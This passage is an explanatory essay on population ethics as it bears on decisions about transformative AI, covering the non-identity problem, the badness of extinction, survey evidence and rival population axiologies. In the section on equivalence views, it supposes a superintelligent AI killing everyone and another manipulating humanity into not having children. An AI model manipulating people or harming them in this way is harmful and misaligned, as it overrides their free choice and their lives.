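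Later decisions often pose an easier version of the non-identity problem. People born into a lock-in may owe their existence to the original deployment, but not to decisions the regime makes after their birth, such as keeping them under surveillance. If the regime could free them and chooses not to, it leaves those same people worse off. The non-identity problem may therefore excuse those who set up a lock-in but not those who maintain it.

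Finally, the argument assumes that the people created will have lives worth living, so it does not excuse a choice that leads to great suffering. David Heyd disagrees because he thinks we cannot compare a life with never existing, however bad the life is. Sam's case is a good reason to reject this view, because his fifty years of suffering are bad for him without any comparison. Even the person-affecting view that Pummer describes in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* requires us not to create miserable people, though it does not require us to create happy ones.

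### A test for the assessor

For each group a decision affects, an assessor can ask whether the same people would exist under both options and, if not, whether the same number of people would.

| Who would exist | Example | How to compare the options |
|---|---|---|
| The same people | People alive at deployment are at 40 or at 60 | Person by person; whoever is worse off has suffered harm in the ordinary sense |
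| Different people, equal in number | 10 billion people at 40, or 10 billion others at 60 | By how well each group lives, with full or reduced weight depending on the moral view |
| A different number of people | 20 billion people at 40, or 10 billion others at 60 | With a rule for ranking populations of different sizes |

A decision usually involves more than one row, so it helps to apply the test group by group. Parfit thinks we can ignore a choice's effects on the identity and number of future people when we cannot predict them, as with most everyday choices. A government deciding on transformative AI can predict that its decision will change who is born, and any change in the risk of extinction also changes the expected number of people. In the last row, total welfare is 800 billion under haste and 600 billion under care, although everyone under haste is worse off than anyone under care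 would have been. Principle Q does not apply there because the two outcomes have different numbers of people.

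## Deciding whether extinction is worse than the deaths it causes

Extinction would reduce the number of future people more than any other outcome could, because there would be none. Philosophers disagree about whether the loss of all later generations makes extinction worse than the deaths it causes and, if so, by how much.

Much of the debate goes back to a comparison of three outcomes in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984): peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and one that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to think that the greater difference is between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

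Parfit thought the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the first war. The first war would kill about 8.1 billion of the people alive today, and the second only 82 million more, so the number of deaths can't explain his view. He was thinking of the time that humanity would lose. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history lasted a day, civilisation so far would have taken a fraction of a second.

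Parfit thought two groups would agree with him that extinction is worse than the deaths it causes. Classical utilitarians would point to the lost happiness of all the people who would have lived. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness, but cares about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, and expects the highest achievements to come in future centuries. Parfit had particular hopes for non-religious ethics, which few people had studied systematically before about 1960.

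The utilitarian argument depends on a recovery after the first war, which some of the earlier models of family size don't predict. If the population stayed 99% smaller forever, with people living as well as before, the second war would remove only the last 1% of future happiness, so the first difference would be greater. The other group's argument depends less on a recovery, because 82 million people could still do science and write music, though probably more slowly.

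### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts the positions by distinguishing *going extinct*, the process by which the last people die, from *being extinct*, the condition that follows. Similarly, a person can fear the pain of dying without minding being dead, or can mind both.

Nearly everyone thinks going extinct is bad if it involves suffering or early death. On an *equivalence view*, extinction is bad only because of that suffering and those deaths. On a *further-loss view*, it is also bad for other reasons, such as the loss of future happiness. *Pro-extinctionists* think that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. If a catastrophe grows worse as more people die, then when the last person dies, its badness levels off on the equivalence view, jumps on the further-loss view and falls on the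 pro-extinctionist view.

Two cases help distinguish the views. In the first, a superintelligent AI kills everyone within a week. In the second, AI does most of the work and people live comfortably, but they freely choose to stop having children, and the last person dies of old age after about 120 years.

The second case could in principle happen without everyone staying childless or anyone deciding that humanity should go extinct. Torres notes that humanity would eventually die out if birth rates stayed too low, and that estimates of the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to survive range from 150 to 40,000. In the earlier projection with 1.5 children per couple, the population would fall below 40,000 after about 1,300 years and below 150 after about 1,900.

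### Equivalence views

Torres gives Jan Narveson's version of utilitarianism as an example of an equivalence view. Narveson sees nothing bad in people choosing to have no children, even if humanity dies out as a result, and concludes that we have no duty to keep the species going.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar result using *contractualism*, on which an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017) considers four objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. Only the last two survive, because they are the only ones that existing people could raise on their own behalf. If extinction does nothing to anyone against their will, nobody has grounds to reject a principle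 that permits it.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nothing in contractualism prevents possible people from having a claim to exist. Parfit's later view that existence can benefit a person would support such a claim. A contractualist can answer that a complaint needs somebody to make it. If we create a child who suffers terribly, that child can complain, but if we don't create a happy child, nobody can. This answer seems right if morality consists of what we owe to particular people, but it won't persuade someone who thinks outcomes can be bad in other ways.

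On an equivalence view, it would still be bad for the AI to kill everyone. Torres, who holds such a view with some qualifications, calls this kind of extinction the worst possible catastrophe, because no other could kill as many people. It might also involve a kind of suffering that smaller disasters don't. In hard times people tell each other that it's not the end of the world, but they couldn't say this during the week in which the AI was killing everyone. If the AI instead killed everyone instantly and without warning, how bad this was would depend on whether death is bad for the person who dies. Epicureans deny that it is, so an Epicurean with an equivalence view would have little to object to. Many people will take this as a reason to reject either Epicureanism or the equivalence view.

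On equivalence views, the childless world is bad only if its last inhabitants suffer. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler expects that many people would despair if they knew extinction was near, and would stop caring about much of what gives their lives value. Machines could care for the old and grow food but might not prevent this despair. People who had chosen to be the last generation might feel it less.

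The choice also has to be free. In one of Torres's scenarios, a superintelligent AI uses its skill at social manipulation to convince everybody that having children is wrong. Torres thinks equivalence theorists would presumably accept the resulting extinction if the AI relied on good philosophical arguments and coerced nobody. But people might be unable to tell a good argument from manipulation by a much cleverer system, in which case even an equivalence theorist should worry about an AI that talks humanity out of having children.

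### What else might be lost

The most familiar loss beyond the deaths themselves is the welfare future people would have had, and on the total view it can outweigh everything else. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy but wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". In 2013, Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage wrote that billions of painful deaths would be "by far, not the worst thing" about extinction, because the absence of future generations would be worse. Whether it would be worse depends on how those generations would live. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that even someone confident that survival is good may need to know exactly how good before deciding how much weight to put on reducing extinction risk.

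Other further losses don't depend on how happy future people would be. Torres collects several.

- Humanity would leave projects unfinished, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe or a lasting world peace.
- As far as we know, only humans can take moral responsibility for what they do. The philosopher Hans Jonas concluded that we have a duty not to destroy the possibility of such life in the future.
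- If we are alone in the universe, our extinction would remove the only beings that will ever choose between right and wrong. This is the argument from cosmic significance.
- To value something is partly to want it to last, according to Scheffler, and friendship, singing and jokes would end with us.
- Nobody would remember the dead. The philosopher Günther Anders called this their "second death".

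These reasons have different implications for how many people need to survive. Jonas's argument requires only a small community of responsible people, so on that argument alone Parfit's first war is much less bad than the second, even if the population never recovers. Jonas might also object to a comfortable lock-in where people no longer decide anything important, since that too could end moral responsibility. The argument from unfinished projects would no longer apply if we finished them. The argument from cosmic significance would be weaker if other moral agents existed on distant planets or in computers.

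An equivalence theorist will ask who suffers these losses, since nobody would be left to miss science or singing. Some of them may fall on the people who die. A scientist might spend her life on a cure that she doesn't expect to see completed. If everyone dies, her plan fails, and this is arguably bad for her even if she never finds out. So one can believe in further losses without holding an impersonal view. But this answer is weaker in the childless world, where people have willingly given up such plans.

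Further-loss views also seem to threaten people's freedom to remain childless, because if a universal refusal to have children is a terrible crime, somebody seems to have a duty to have them. Someone with a further-loss view can avoid this conclusion by separating what is bad from what is wrong. The childless world may be a great misfortune even though nobody in it has acted wrongly, just as the death of a language can be a loss even though every parent was free to teach their children another one. A government could then pay for childcare or fertility treatment but not force anyone to use it. This position is more plausible than Sidgwick's, but it requires some limit on what people must do to improve the world.

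### The case for welcoming extinction

The pro-extinctionist David Benatar argues that a world with people contains pleasures, which are good, and pains, which are bad. In an empty world, he argues, the absence of pain is good, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody misses out on it. He concludes that the empty world is better and that having children is wrong.

Benatar's argument is weakest where it treats pleasure and pain differently. If the absence of pain can be good when nobody exists to enjoy it, the absence of pleasure could also be bad without anyone to miss it. Benatar's supporters can say that the difference explains why we must not create a miserable child but needn't create a happy one. But another possible explanation is that we have strong reasons to prevent suffering and weaker ones to create happiness, as Parfit allows. In that case, enough happiness could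 still make a populated world better than an empty one.

Another argument relies on how bad life is for many people. Torres cites 712 million people in extreme poverty, 280 million with depression, and large numbers affected by violence, slavery and chronic pain. Successful transformative AI could weaken this argument considerably, since a world without poverty or disease would have far less suffering to weigh against its happiness. It would not weaken Benatar's argument in the same way, because even a very good life contains some pain.

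The environmental argument that other species would be better off without us is no reason to welcome an AI that wipes out humans and then strips the planet for materials.

Almost all pro-extinctionists oppose killing. Benatar distinguishes "killing-extinction" from "dying-extinction" and accepts only dying-extinction, in which people stop having children. He also thinks life might become so wretched for the last generation that having a few more children would be justified to make the decline more gradual.

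### Where the verdicts part

| View | An AI kills everyone within a week | People freely stop having children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Terrible, because of the suffering and 8.2 billion early deaths | Not bad, apart from any hardship in the last generations |
| Further-loss | Terrible for the same reasons, and worse because of everything that is lost | Bad, and on some versions almost as bad as the killing |
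| Pro-extinctionist | Terrible while it happens, but the empty world that follows is better than a populated one | Better than continuing, and perhaps good |

All three views condemn the killing, but a government trying to make AI safe must choose between them when it has to decide which danger to reduce. Suppose it can afford only one of two programmes. The first lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, which avoids 82 million expected deaths. The second lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills half of humanity by three points, which avoids 123 million. On an equivalence view, the second programme is better. If the survivors of the smaller catastrophe would recover, the first is better for anyone who thinks the loss from extinction, beyond the deaths it causes, is worse than another 4.1 billion deaths.

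The choice of view may also decide whether waiting five years is better than not waiting. Waiting avoids 328 million expected deaths from extinction but allows up to 310 million from ordinary causes. Someone who holds an equivalence view and counts only deaths will find the two options nearly equal. If the further loss from extinction is as bad as the 8.2 billion deaths it causes, waiting avoids the equivalent of another 328 million deaths and is clearly better.

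A pro-extinctionist who only added up outcomes might prefer the higher risk, because on that view an empty world partly or wholly makes up for the deaths. Benatar can avoid this conclusion only if his objection to killing is a limit on what anyone may do, regardless of how the outcomes add up.

### How people answer Parfit's question

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction about what most people believe. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They chose 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible, and they didn't say what caused the catastrophe. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%.

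Other participants saw different versions. Some were reminded to consider the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but not from extinction. Others read about a very long future without war, crime or sadness, which humanity would enjoy unless it went extinct. The table shows how many found the second difference greater, as Parfit did.

| Participants | No added information | Reminder of the long term | Very good future |
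|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| US public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | Not tested | 77% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk | 86% | Not tested | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 participants and the American one 855, divided among five versions. The student sample had 196, and the group devoted to reducing existential risk had only 71. The percentages exclude participants who ranked the outcomes differently, including about a third of the students who received no added information.

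The remaining two versions made the victims less prominent. When the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, 44% of the British participants and 35% of the Americans found the second difference greater. When it left people unable to have children instead of killing them, the figures were 47% and 29%, and the American figure did not differ significantly from the 19% in the original version. This version resembles the childless world but does not test it, because people who are made sterile did not choose to be childless.

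Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think mainly of the victims and neglect the long term, and warn that the unprompted answers may not reflect people's considered views. This reading is reasonable, but the prompted answers have problems too. The reminder directs participants' attention, which may suggest the answer the researchers want. The description also presents a very good future as certain, while a real government has to allow for great suffering and bad lock-in. The 77% figure therefore reflects views about losing a wonderful future, and fewer people might agree if the future were only likely to be decent.

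The question also can't distinguish equivalence views from moderate further-loss views. With 8.2 billion people alive, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.56 billion and extinction kills another 1.64 billion. Someone who counts deaths and adds a further loss for extinction will find the second difference greater only if that loss is worse than 4.92 billion deaths. Someone who thinks the loss is as bad as 4 billion deaths would give the same answer as a strict equivalence theorist. So the 77% of British participants who originally found the first difference greater may include many who think extinction involves a serious further loss.

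There is some evidence that people care about humanity's survival for its own sake. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) report that the reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. The first two are concerns beyond the deaths themselves. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity* found that people preferred a small human population that lasts longer, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ends sooner. This suggests that they value the continuation of humanity as well as the welfare of the people in it.

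### How much priority people give to preventing extinction

In the three surveys that Coleman and colleagues ran in the United States and China, 66% to 70% of participants said that extinction within about a century would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The researchers published the results in 2026 but collected the data between July 2022 and March 2024, so the responses don't reflect later developments in AI.

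When asked about extinction on its own, 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when 251 other Americans ranked eight issues by importance, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. It came ahead only of transport and car crashes.

Participants also said how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve the highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, although the median estimates of the actual chance were 5% and 15%. Even on an equivalence view, these thresholds are strangely high, since a 5% chance of extinction means 410 million expected deaths.

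Researchers tried to change these priorities in two experiments. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half of the participants were initially asked how likely a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it should come first. Answering this question lowered their median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no more priority over issues such as healthcare than the other participants did. In the second experiment, participants were taught to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. This didn't raise the priority they gave to extinction either, and it lowered their estimates of how likely extinction was.

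This does not show that most people hold an equivalence view. Someone may rank healthcare first because they think extinction is unlikely, doubt that the government can do much about it, or feel more responsible for people who are suffering now. The last reason is probably the most relevant here, but Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine it rigorously.

Even a clear majority would not show which view is correct, since most people can be wrong about a moral question. Surveys are more useful for checking claims about what people find intuitive, which philosophers often base on their own reactions. They can also show how stable an intuition is. A belief is weak support for an argument if half the people who hold it would drop it after reading a short paragraph about the long term. But an intuition that changes after a paragraph about utopia might change back after one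 about lock-in, and nobody seems to have tested this.

These studies also don't test whether people judge extinction differently when an AI causes it. The recent surveys on AI, including *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measure how likely people think a catastrophe is rather than how bad they think it would be. Coleman and colleagues mention advanced AI only as one of several possible causes. People might judge extinction by AI more harshly than extinction by an asteroid because somebody chose to build the system, or less harshly if they thought of the AI as humanity's successor.

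## Choosing a rule for comparing populations of different sizes

Someone who thinks the loss of later generations makes extinction worse still has to decide how much worse, and whether that depends on how well those generations would have lived. A world with few people who live very well might be better or worse than one with many more people who live modestly.

Philosophers call a rule for ranking such outcomes a *population axiology*. The rules below apply to everyone who ever lives and assume that the outcomes differ only in people's welfare. Most of them also need an exact zero on the welfare scale. *The structure of critical sets*, by Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, places zero at a life that is neither better nor worse for the person living it than a life without any experiences.

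### The rules and their formulas

*Population Ethics*, an online introduction, sorts the main proposals into five groups. Greaves gives formulas for them in *Population axiology*. We can write these formulas using *n* for the number of people who ever live and *W* for the sum of their welfare.

| Rule | Value of an outcome |
|---|---|
| Total view | *W* |
| Average view | *W ÷ n* |
| Critical-level view | *W − α × n* |
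| Variable-value view | *(W ÷ n) × g(n)* |
| Person-affecting view (one version) | The welfare of those who exist whatever we choose |

On the critical-level view, each life adds its welfare minus a fixed level, α, to the value of the world. If α is 10, a person with welfare 40 adds 30 and a person with welfare 1 subtracts 9. On the variable-value view, *g* rises with the number of people but levels off. Adding a person therefore raises *g* a lot when the population is small and hardly at all when it is huge, so the results are close to the total view for small populations and to the average view for large ones.

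Person-affecting views treat some people as extra and give their welfare less weight or none. The version in the table counts only people who exist under every option. Greaves also describes versions that count only people alive now, or only people who actually exist at some time.

These views come in narrow and wide forms, which differ over the non-identity problem. A *narrow* view compares each person only with themselves, so anyone who exists in just one of two outcomes is extra. A *wide* view also matches people with themselves first, but then pairs the remaining people in one outcome with different people in the other, as Thornley explains in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*. Only people left unpaired are extra.

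Some person-affecting views minimise harm instead of adding up welfare. A person's harm in an outcome is

*the most welfare they could have had − the welfare they have*,

and the best outcome is the one with the least harm, summed over the people who exist in it.

### Three worlds

Suppose a decision leads to one of three worlds. In World A, 8 billion people live at a welfare level of 60 and nobody comes after them. In World B, the same 8 billion live at 50, and 80 billion people follow at 40. In World C, the same 8 billion live at 50, and 10,000 billion people follow at 1, a level at which life is barely worth living. The sums below are in billions.

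| Rule | World A | World B | World C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 8 × 60 = 480 | 400 + 3,200 = 3,600 | 400 + 10,000 = 10,400 | C, B, A |
| Average view | 480 ÷ 8 = 60 | 3,600 ÷ 88 ≈ 40.9 | 10,400 ÷ 10,008 ≈ 1.04 | A, B, C |
| Critical level of 10 | 480 − 80 = 400 | 3,600 − 880 = 2,720 | 10,400 − 100,080 = −89,680 | B, A, C |
| Counting only the first 8 billion | 480 | 400 | 400 | A, then B and C tied |

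Minimising harm gives the same ranking as the last row. The first 8 billion people lose 10 points each in B and C compared with A, and the later people lose nothing, because each exists in only one world. A wide view breaks the tie between B and C. It pairs the 80 billion later people in B with 80 billion of the later people in C, and each person in B is 39 points better off than their counterpart.

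Any critical level from 1 to 38 gives the same ranking: B, A, C. A level of 0.5 gives the total view's ranking, and a level of 40 gives the average view's.

The variable-value view's ranking depends on how quickly *g* levels off. If *g(n)* is *n ÷ (n + 100 billion)*, worlds A, B and C score about 4.4, 19.1 and 1.0, so B ranks first and C last. Replacing the 100 billion with 1 billion gives the average view's ranking, and replacing it with 10,000 billion gives the total view's. A government that adopted this view would therefore also have to choose a curve before it could tell which world to aim for.

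The averages in the table leave out everyone who has already died, although a rule about all of history should include them. If 100 billion people lived before us at an average level of 10, the averages become about 13.7 for A, 24.5 for B and 1.1 for C, so World B now comes first.

This is the same ranking as with a critical level of 10, for a reason that *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* explains. When our choices leave a large enough "background population" unaffected, the average view converges on a critical-level view. If *N* people already have an average welfare of *b*, adding *n* people with a total welfare of *W* changes the average by

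*(W − b × n) ÷ (N + n)*.

When *N* is much larger than *n*, the divisor hardly varies between options, so the ranking depends on *W − b × n*, which is the critical-level formula with the background average as the critical level.

### The main cost of each rule

The total view ranks World C first, even though nearly everyone there has a life barely worth living. This is an instance of what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) quotes his original formulation, which says that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there must be some much larger population whose existence would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. On the total view, slightly more than 3,200 billion later people at 1 are enough to make a world better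 than B.

Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Greaves reports that Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer argue that our reaction to it comes from biases. One plausible bias is that we can't picture the difference between a billion people and a trillion, so we compare one good life with one poor one and ignore the numbers. But the same difficulty affects our judgements in favour of large populations, so it is a reason to trust intuitions about large numbers less, whichever side they support.

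The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but implies something arguably worse. Suppose we can add either 80 billion people at 40 or 1 billion people at −50, whose lives are full of suffering, to World A. Adding the people at 40 lowers the average to about 41.8, while adding the suffering people lowers it only to 47.8, so the average view implies that adding the suffering people is better. Economists and philosophers call this the *sadistic conclusion*.

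A critical level of 10 has the same problem. Adding 100 people at 5 lowers the value of the world by 500, but adding 10 people at −20 lowers it by only 300. Raising the level makes this worse, because adding even better lives then counts as lowering the world's value. Lowering it brings back something close to the Repugnant Conclusion: for any number of excellent lives, some enormous population slightly above the critical level is better. A defender has to find a level at which lives seem good enough to make this conclusion acceptable, but not so good that it is absurd to regret adding them.

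Parfit (2016) thinks the name "sadistic conclusion" is unfair, since people who accept it would regret the suffering. He also describes a milder view, on which lives between zero and the critical level have neither positive nor negative value. This view avoids the sadistic conclusion, but it implies that it would be no worse if people in this range had lives barely worth living instead of nearly good ones. He suggests calling this the Callous Conclusion.

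In a separate paper, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga study a broad class of variable-value views. They prove that, under a mild condition on what happens as populations grow, any view in this class that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

Theodore Sider constructed a rule that avoids both, to show that this was possible rather than as a serious proposal. It ranks happy people from best off to worst off and gives each successive person less weight. If each weight is two thirds of the one before, a world where everyone is at 1 can never be worth more than 3, however many people live in it. But the rule favours inequality. Two people at 100 and 20 are worth 100 + 13.3 = 113.3, while the same two at 65 each are worth 65 + 43.3 = 108.3. Anyone who wants a fair distribution, or merely more welfare, has reason to reject this, since the equal pair has a total welfare of 130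 and the unequal pair has 120.

Counting only existing people has a different problem, which is that it disregards future lives. In World D, the same 8 billion people at 50 are followed by 80 billion people at −50. If we count only the first 8 billion, D is as good as B, where the later people have good lives. A decision-maker with this view would be indifferent between a flourishing future and centuries of torture, as long as the present generation was equally well off in both.

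The list of options can also change whom this rule counts. Suppose two safety policies would both lead to the same child being born, but she would be happier under one of them. The rule counts her because she exists either way, so it favours the policy that makes her happier. If we add a third option under which she is never born, she no longer exists in every case, and the rule ignores her welfare even when comparing the original two policies. Extinction always provides such a third option unless, as before, we set catastrophes aside when deciding who counts as born either way.

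### The asymmetry

Most defenders of person-affecting views would condemn World D, because they think we have a duty not to create miserable lives but no duty to create happy ones. This is the *procreation asymmetry*. Pummer illustrates it with two buttons. One creates Eve, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering, and the other creates Zeke, who would have 60 years of suffering and no happiness. It is clearly wrong to create Zeke, but many people think it is permissible not to create Eve, because she would never exist to complain.

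The asymmetry is easy to believe but hard to turn into a ranking of worlds. John Broome points out that adding a happy person can't always leave a world exactly as good as before. Suppose we could add a person with welfare 5 or the same person with welfare 100. If each addition left the world equally good, the two larger worlds would be equally good, but the one where the person has 100 is clearly better. A defender of the asymmetry has to say either that adding a happy person makes the world neither better, worse, nor equally good, or that the asymmetry is about what we may do rather than which world is best.

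A strict asymmetry also implies that a long and mostly happy future can be worse than no future. Suppose 80 billion later people have a welfare level of 40 and 1 billion have a level of −20. If only the bad lives count, this future has a value of −20 billion, and it would be better if nobody lived after us. Thornley calls a view *very hard* if no amount of happiness among extra people can justify creating any miserable ones. Since any realistic future will include some miserable lives, such a view counts against continuing humanity at all. On *hard* views, happy extra lives can make up for miserable ones but not for harm to existing people, while on *soft* views they can make up for both. The asymmetry is much more plausible in a hard or soft form.

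### What the impossibility theorems prove

Parfit hoped that somebody would eventually find a rule without serious flaws, which he called Theory X. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius and others have since proved that certain sets of attractive conditions are inconsistent. No rule can satisfy every condition in such a set, so we can't find Theory X unless we give up at least one of them.

A simple argument of this kind uses two principles. The *Mere Addition Principle* is that adding people with lives worth living, without affecting anyone else, doesn't make a world worse. The other is that, of two populations of the same size, one with more total welfare and perfect equality is better.

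1. Start with World A, 8 billion people at 60.
2. Add 10,000 billion people at 1. By the Mere Addition Principle, this world is not worse than A. Its total welfare is 10,480 billion.
3. Now put all 10,008 billion people at 1.1 instead. Their welfare is equal and the total is higher, about 11,009 billion, so this world is better than the one in step 2.
4. The final world is therefore not worse than A. If every pair of worlds can be ranked, it is better than A, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.

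Rejecting the Mere Addition Principle, as the average view does, doesn't solve the problem, which is partly why Arrhenius's work is important. Greaves notes that three of Arrhenius's theorems replace a principle very close to Mere Addition with a condition that rules out sadistic results, and the contradiction remains.

Greaves also notes that every known theorem assumes we must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion or something close to it. Accepting that conclusion is therefore a way to escape all of these theorems. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, likewise start from the formal result that avoiding the conclusion means rejecting some other principle. According to Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, the problem affects not just total utilitarianism but every moral theory on which welfare matters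 at least when other things are equal.

Other possible ways to escape the theorems are to deny that welfare has the fine numerical scale they assume, to accept that some populations can't be ranked, or to let the comparison between two outcomes depend on which other options are available. Meacham (2012) takes the last approach, with a person-affecting account that minimises harm after pairing up different people across outcomes. He claims that it satisfies all of Parfit's requirements, including avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion and solving the non-identity problem. If a person-affecting view can do this, some oddities may be worth accepting.

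### Thornley's dilemma

In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley defines person-affecting views as those on which, all else being equal, we may create people with good lives but don't have to. He argues that every such view has serious problems.

Thornley starts with a choice between creating Amy at a welfare level of 1 and creating Bobby at 100. Narrow views permit either, while wide views require us to create Bobby. Some philosophers have come to accept the narrow verdict, so Thornley adds a third option and calls the resulting case Expanded Non-Identity.

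| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | – | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |

Option 3 is better for Amy than option 1, gives Bobby a good life and makes the two equal. A defender of a narrow view might still permit option 1, but leaving Amy at 1 seems hard to justify to her. We would have to tell her that we didn't help her because doing so meant creating somebody else whose life would be good but could have been even better.

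Permitting option 3 is no easier to defend. It reduces Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 to create Amy, who has a mediocre life. People often object to the total view because it can require us to make some people worse off so that others may exist. Yet even the total view forbids option 3, because total welfare is only 20 in option 3, compared with 100 in option 2.

That leaves only option 2 as permissible. In the original choice, however, the narrow view permitted us to create Amy at 1. Adding option 3 makes this wrong, even though option 3 is itself wrong. Thornley compares this to an anecdote about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie when the choice was apple or blueberry. When the waiter came back to say there was also cherry, Morgenbesser switched to blueberry.

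A defender could say option 3 matters because it shows we could have done more for Amy. Thornley replies that switching to option 2 does nothing for her, since she then never exists. A complaint meant to protect Amy has thus become a reason not to create her. This result is odd but seems less damaging than the other two. What we may do often depends on what else we could have done, and the view at least tells us to choose the outcome that most people think is best.

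Wide views avoid this problem because they require us to create Bobby from the start. Thornley tests these views with a sequence of choices called Two-Shot Non-Identity. We first choose whether to create Amy at 1 or nobody. Once that choice is final, we choose whether to create Bobby at 100 or nobody. In each choice taken separately, we may do either. But if we create Amy and then don't create Bobby, we get the outcome that wide views forbid in the single choice between Amy and Bobby.

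Thornley's argument uses a case with two levers. Pulling the left lever creates Amy, and pulling the right lever prevents Bobby's existence. If someone ties the levers together, we can only pull both or neither, so we face a single choice between Amy and Bobby.

1. On a wide view, pulling both levers is wrong when they are tied together.
2. If the tie makes no moral difference, pulling one after the other is also wrong.
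3. So once we have pulled the left lever, pulling the right one is wrong.
4. If past choices make no moral difference, pulling the right lever is wrong even if we left the other alone.
5. We must therefore always create Bobby, which every person-affecting view denies.

To avoid this, a defender has to say that the tie or the past choice matters. If past choices matter, a friend who asks whether to have a child needs to tell us about their earlier decisions. Someone who once declined to have an extremely happy child might not be permitted to have a very happy one decades later. If the tie matters, it can be acceptable to pull two levers in turn but wrong to pull them together, even though the effects on everybody are the same.

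One reply is that tying the levers together removes two options, creating both people and creating neither. Thornley asks us to imagine four buttons, one each for creating Amy alone, Bobby alone, both and neither. If the extra options made it permissible to create Amy alone, we would be allowed to press her button even with Bobby's right next to it. Nobody attracted to a wide view would want to allow that.

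A better reply is to judge the whole plan in advance. Planning to create only Amy is wrong while we could still create only Bobby. Once Amy exists, creating only Bobby is no longer possible, and we are free to create him or not. If we did anything wrong, we did it when we created Amy without intending to create Bobby too. Thornley objects that the commitment to create Bobby would be for nobody's sake, since it does nothing for Amy, and Bobby supposedly has no claim to exist. The reply works fairly well for one person who can foresee both choices, but less well for governments, since those who decide about population in 2080 will not be the people who deployed the AI, and may know little about the options their predecessors had.

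Thornley's dilemma shows that person-affecting views can't keep all the intuitions that make them attractive. But the impossibility theorems show that the other views can't satisfy every plausible condition either, so someone who rejects person-affecting views because of this dilemma still has to accept the Repugnant Conclusion or give up another condition.

### Happiness as a permission

Pummer distinguishes reasons that can require an act from reasons that can only permit it. Suppose you could save a stranger from a falling boulder by losing your own legs. The stranger's life would count towards requiring you to save them, while the loss of your legs would permit you to refuse but not require you to. Pummer treats happiness in possible lives similarly.

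- The suffering in a life is a requiring reason not to create it.
- The happiness in a life is not a requiring reason to create it.
- The happiness is a permitting reason to create it.

Without the third claim, it would be wrong to have almost any child, because every life contains some suffering. Suppose Amy would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering. The suffering counts against creating her, but the happiness makes creating her permissible. Similarly, Pummer thinks we may create billions of very happy people even if one barely miserable person will exist as a side effect. His view therefore doesn't rule out every realistic future.

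Suppose we could instead create Bobby, with 60 years of happiness and no suffering. Creating Amy is then wrong, because her happiness can make creating her permissible only if it is greater than what the alternative offers. Pummer can therefore condemn careless policies that cause later people to suffer, even if those people would not otherwise have existed.

Pummer's view is less convincing when two lives differ only in happiness. If Amy would have 40 happy years and Bobby 60, and neither would suffer at all, Pummer permits us to create either. He suspects that people who disagree haven't managed to imagine a life without any boredom or frustration. When both lives contain some suffering, he adds a principle on which greater happiness can partly cancel the reason against creating the happier person, so we should create Bobby. These verdicts are better, but they depend heavily on whether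 the lives contain a little suffering. Whether we could object to a comfortable lock-in that deprived people of joy without hurting them might depend on whether they had a few bad months.

Thornley's three-option case also seems to be a problem for Pummer's view. If nobody suffers, Pummer permits creating either Amy at 1 or Bobby at 100. Once creating both at 10 is also an option, creating Amy at 1 is wrong because she could have been happier, and creating both is wrong because Bobby could have been much happier. That leaves only creating Bobby at 100, so Pummer appears to accept the pattern in the story about the pies.

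### Doing without a single ranking

Pummer makes claims about what we may do, without saying which outcomes are best. He denies that making the world better is in itself a reason that can require us to act. This suggests a more general answer to the puzzles, that decisions about possible people don't need a single ranking of outcomes.

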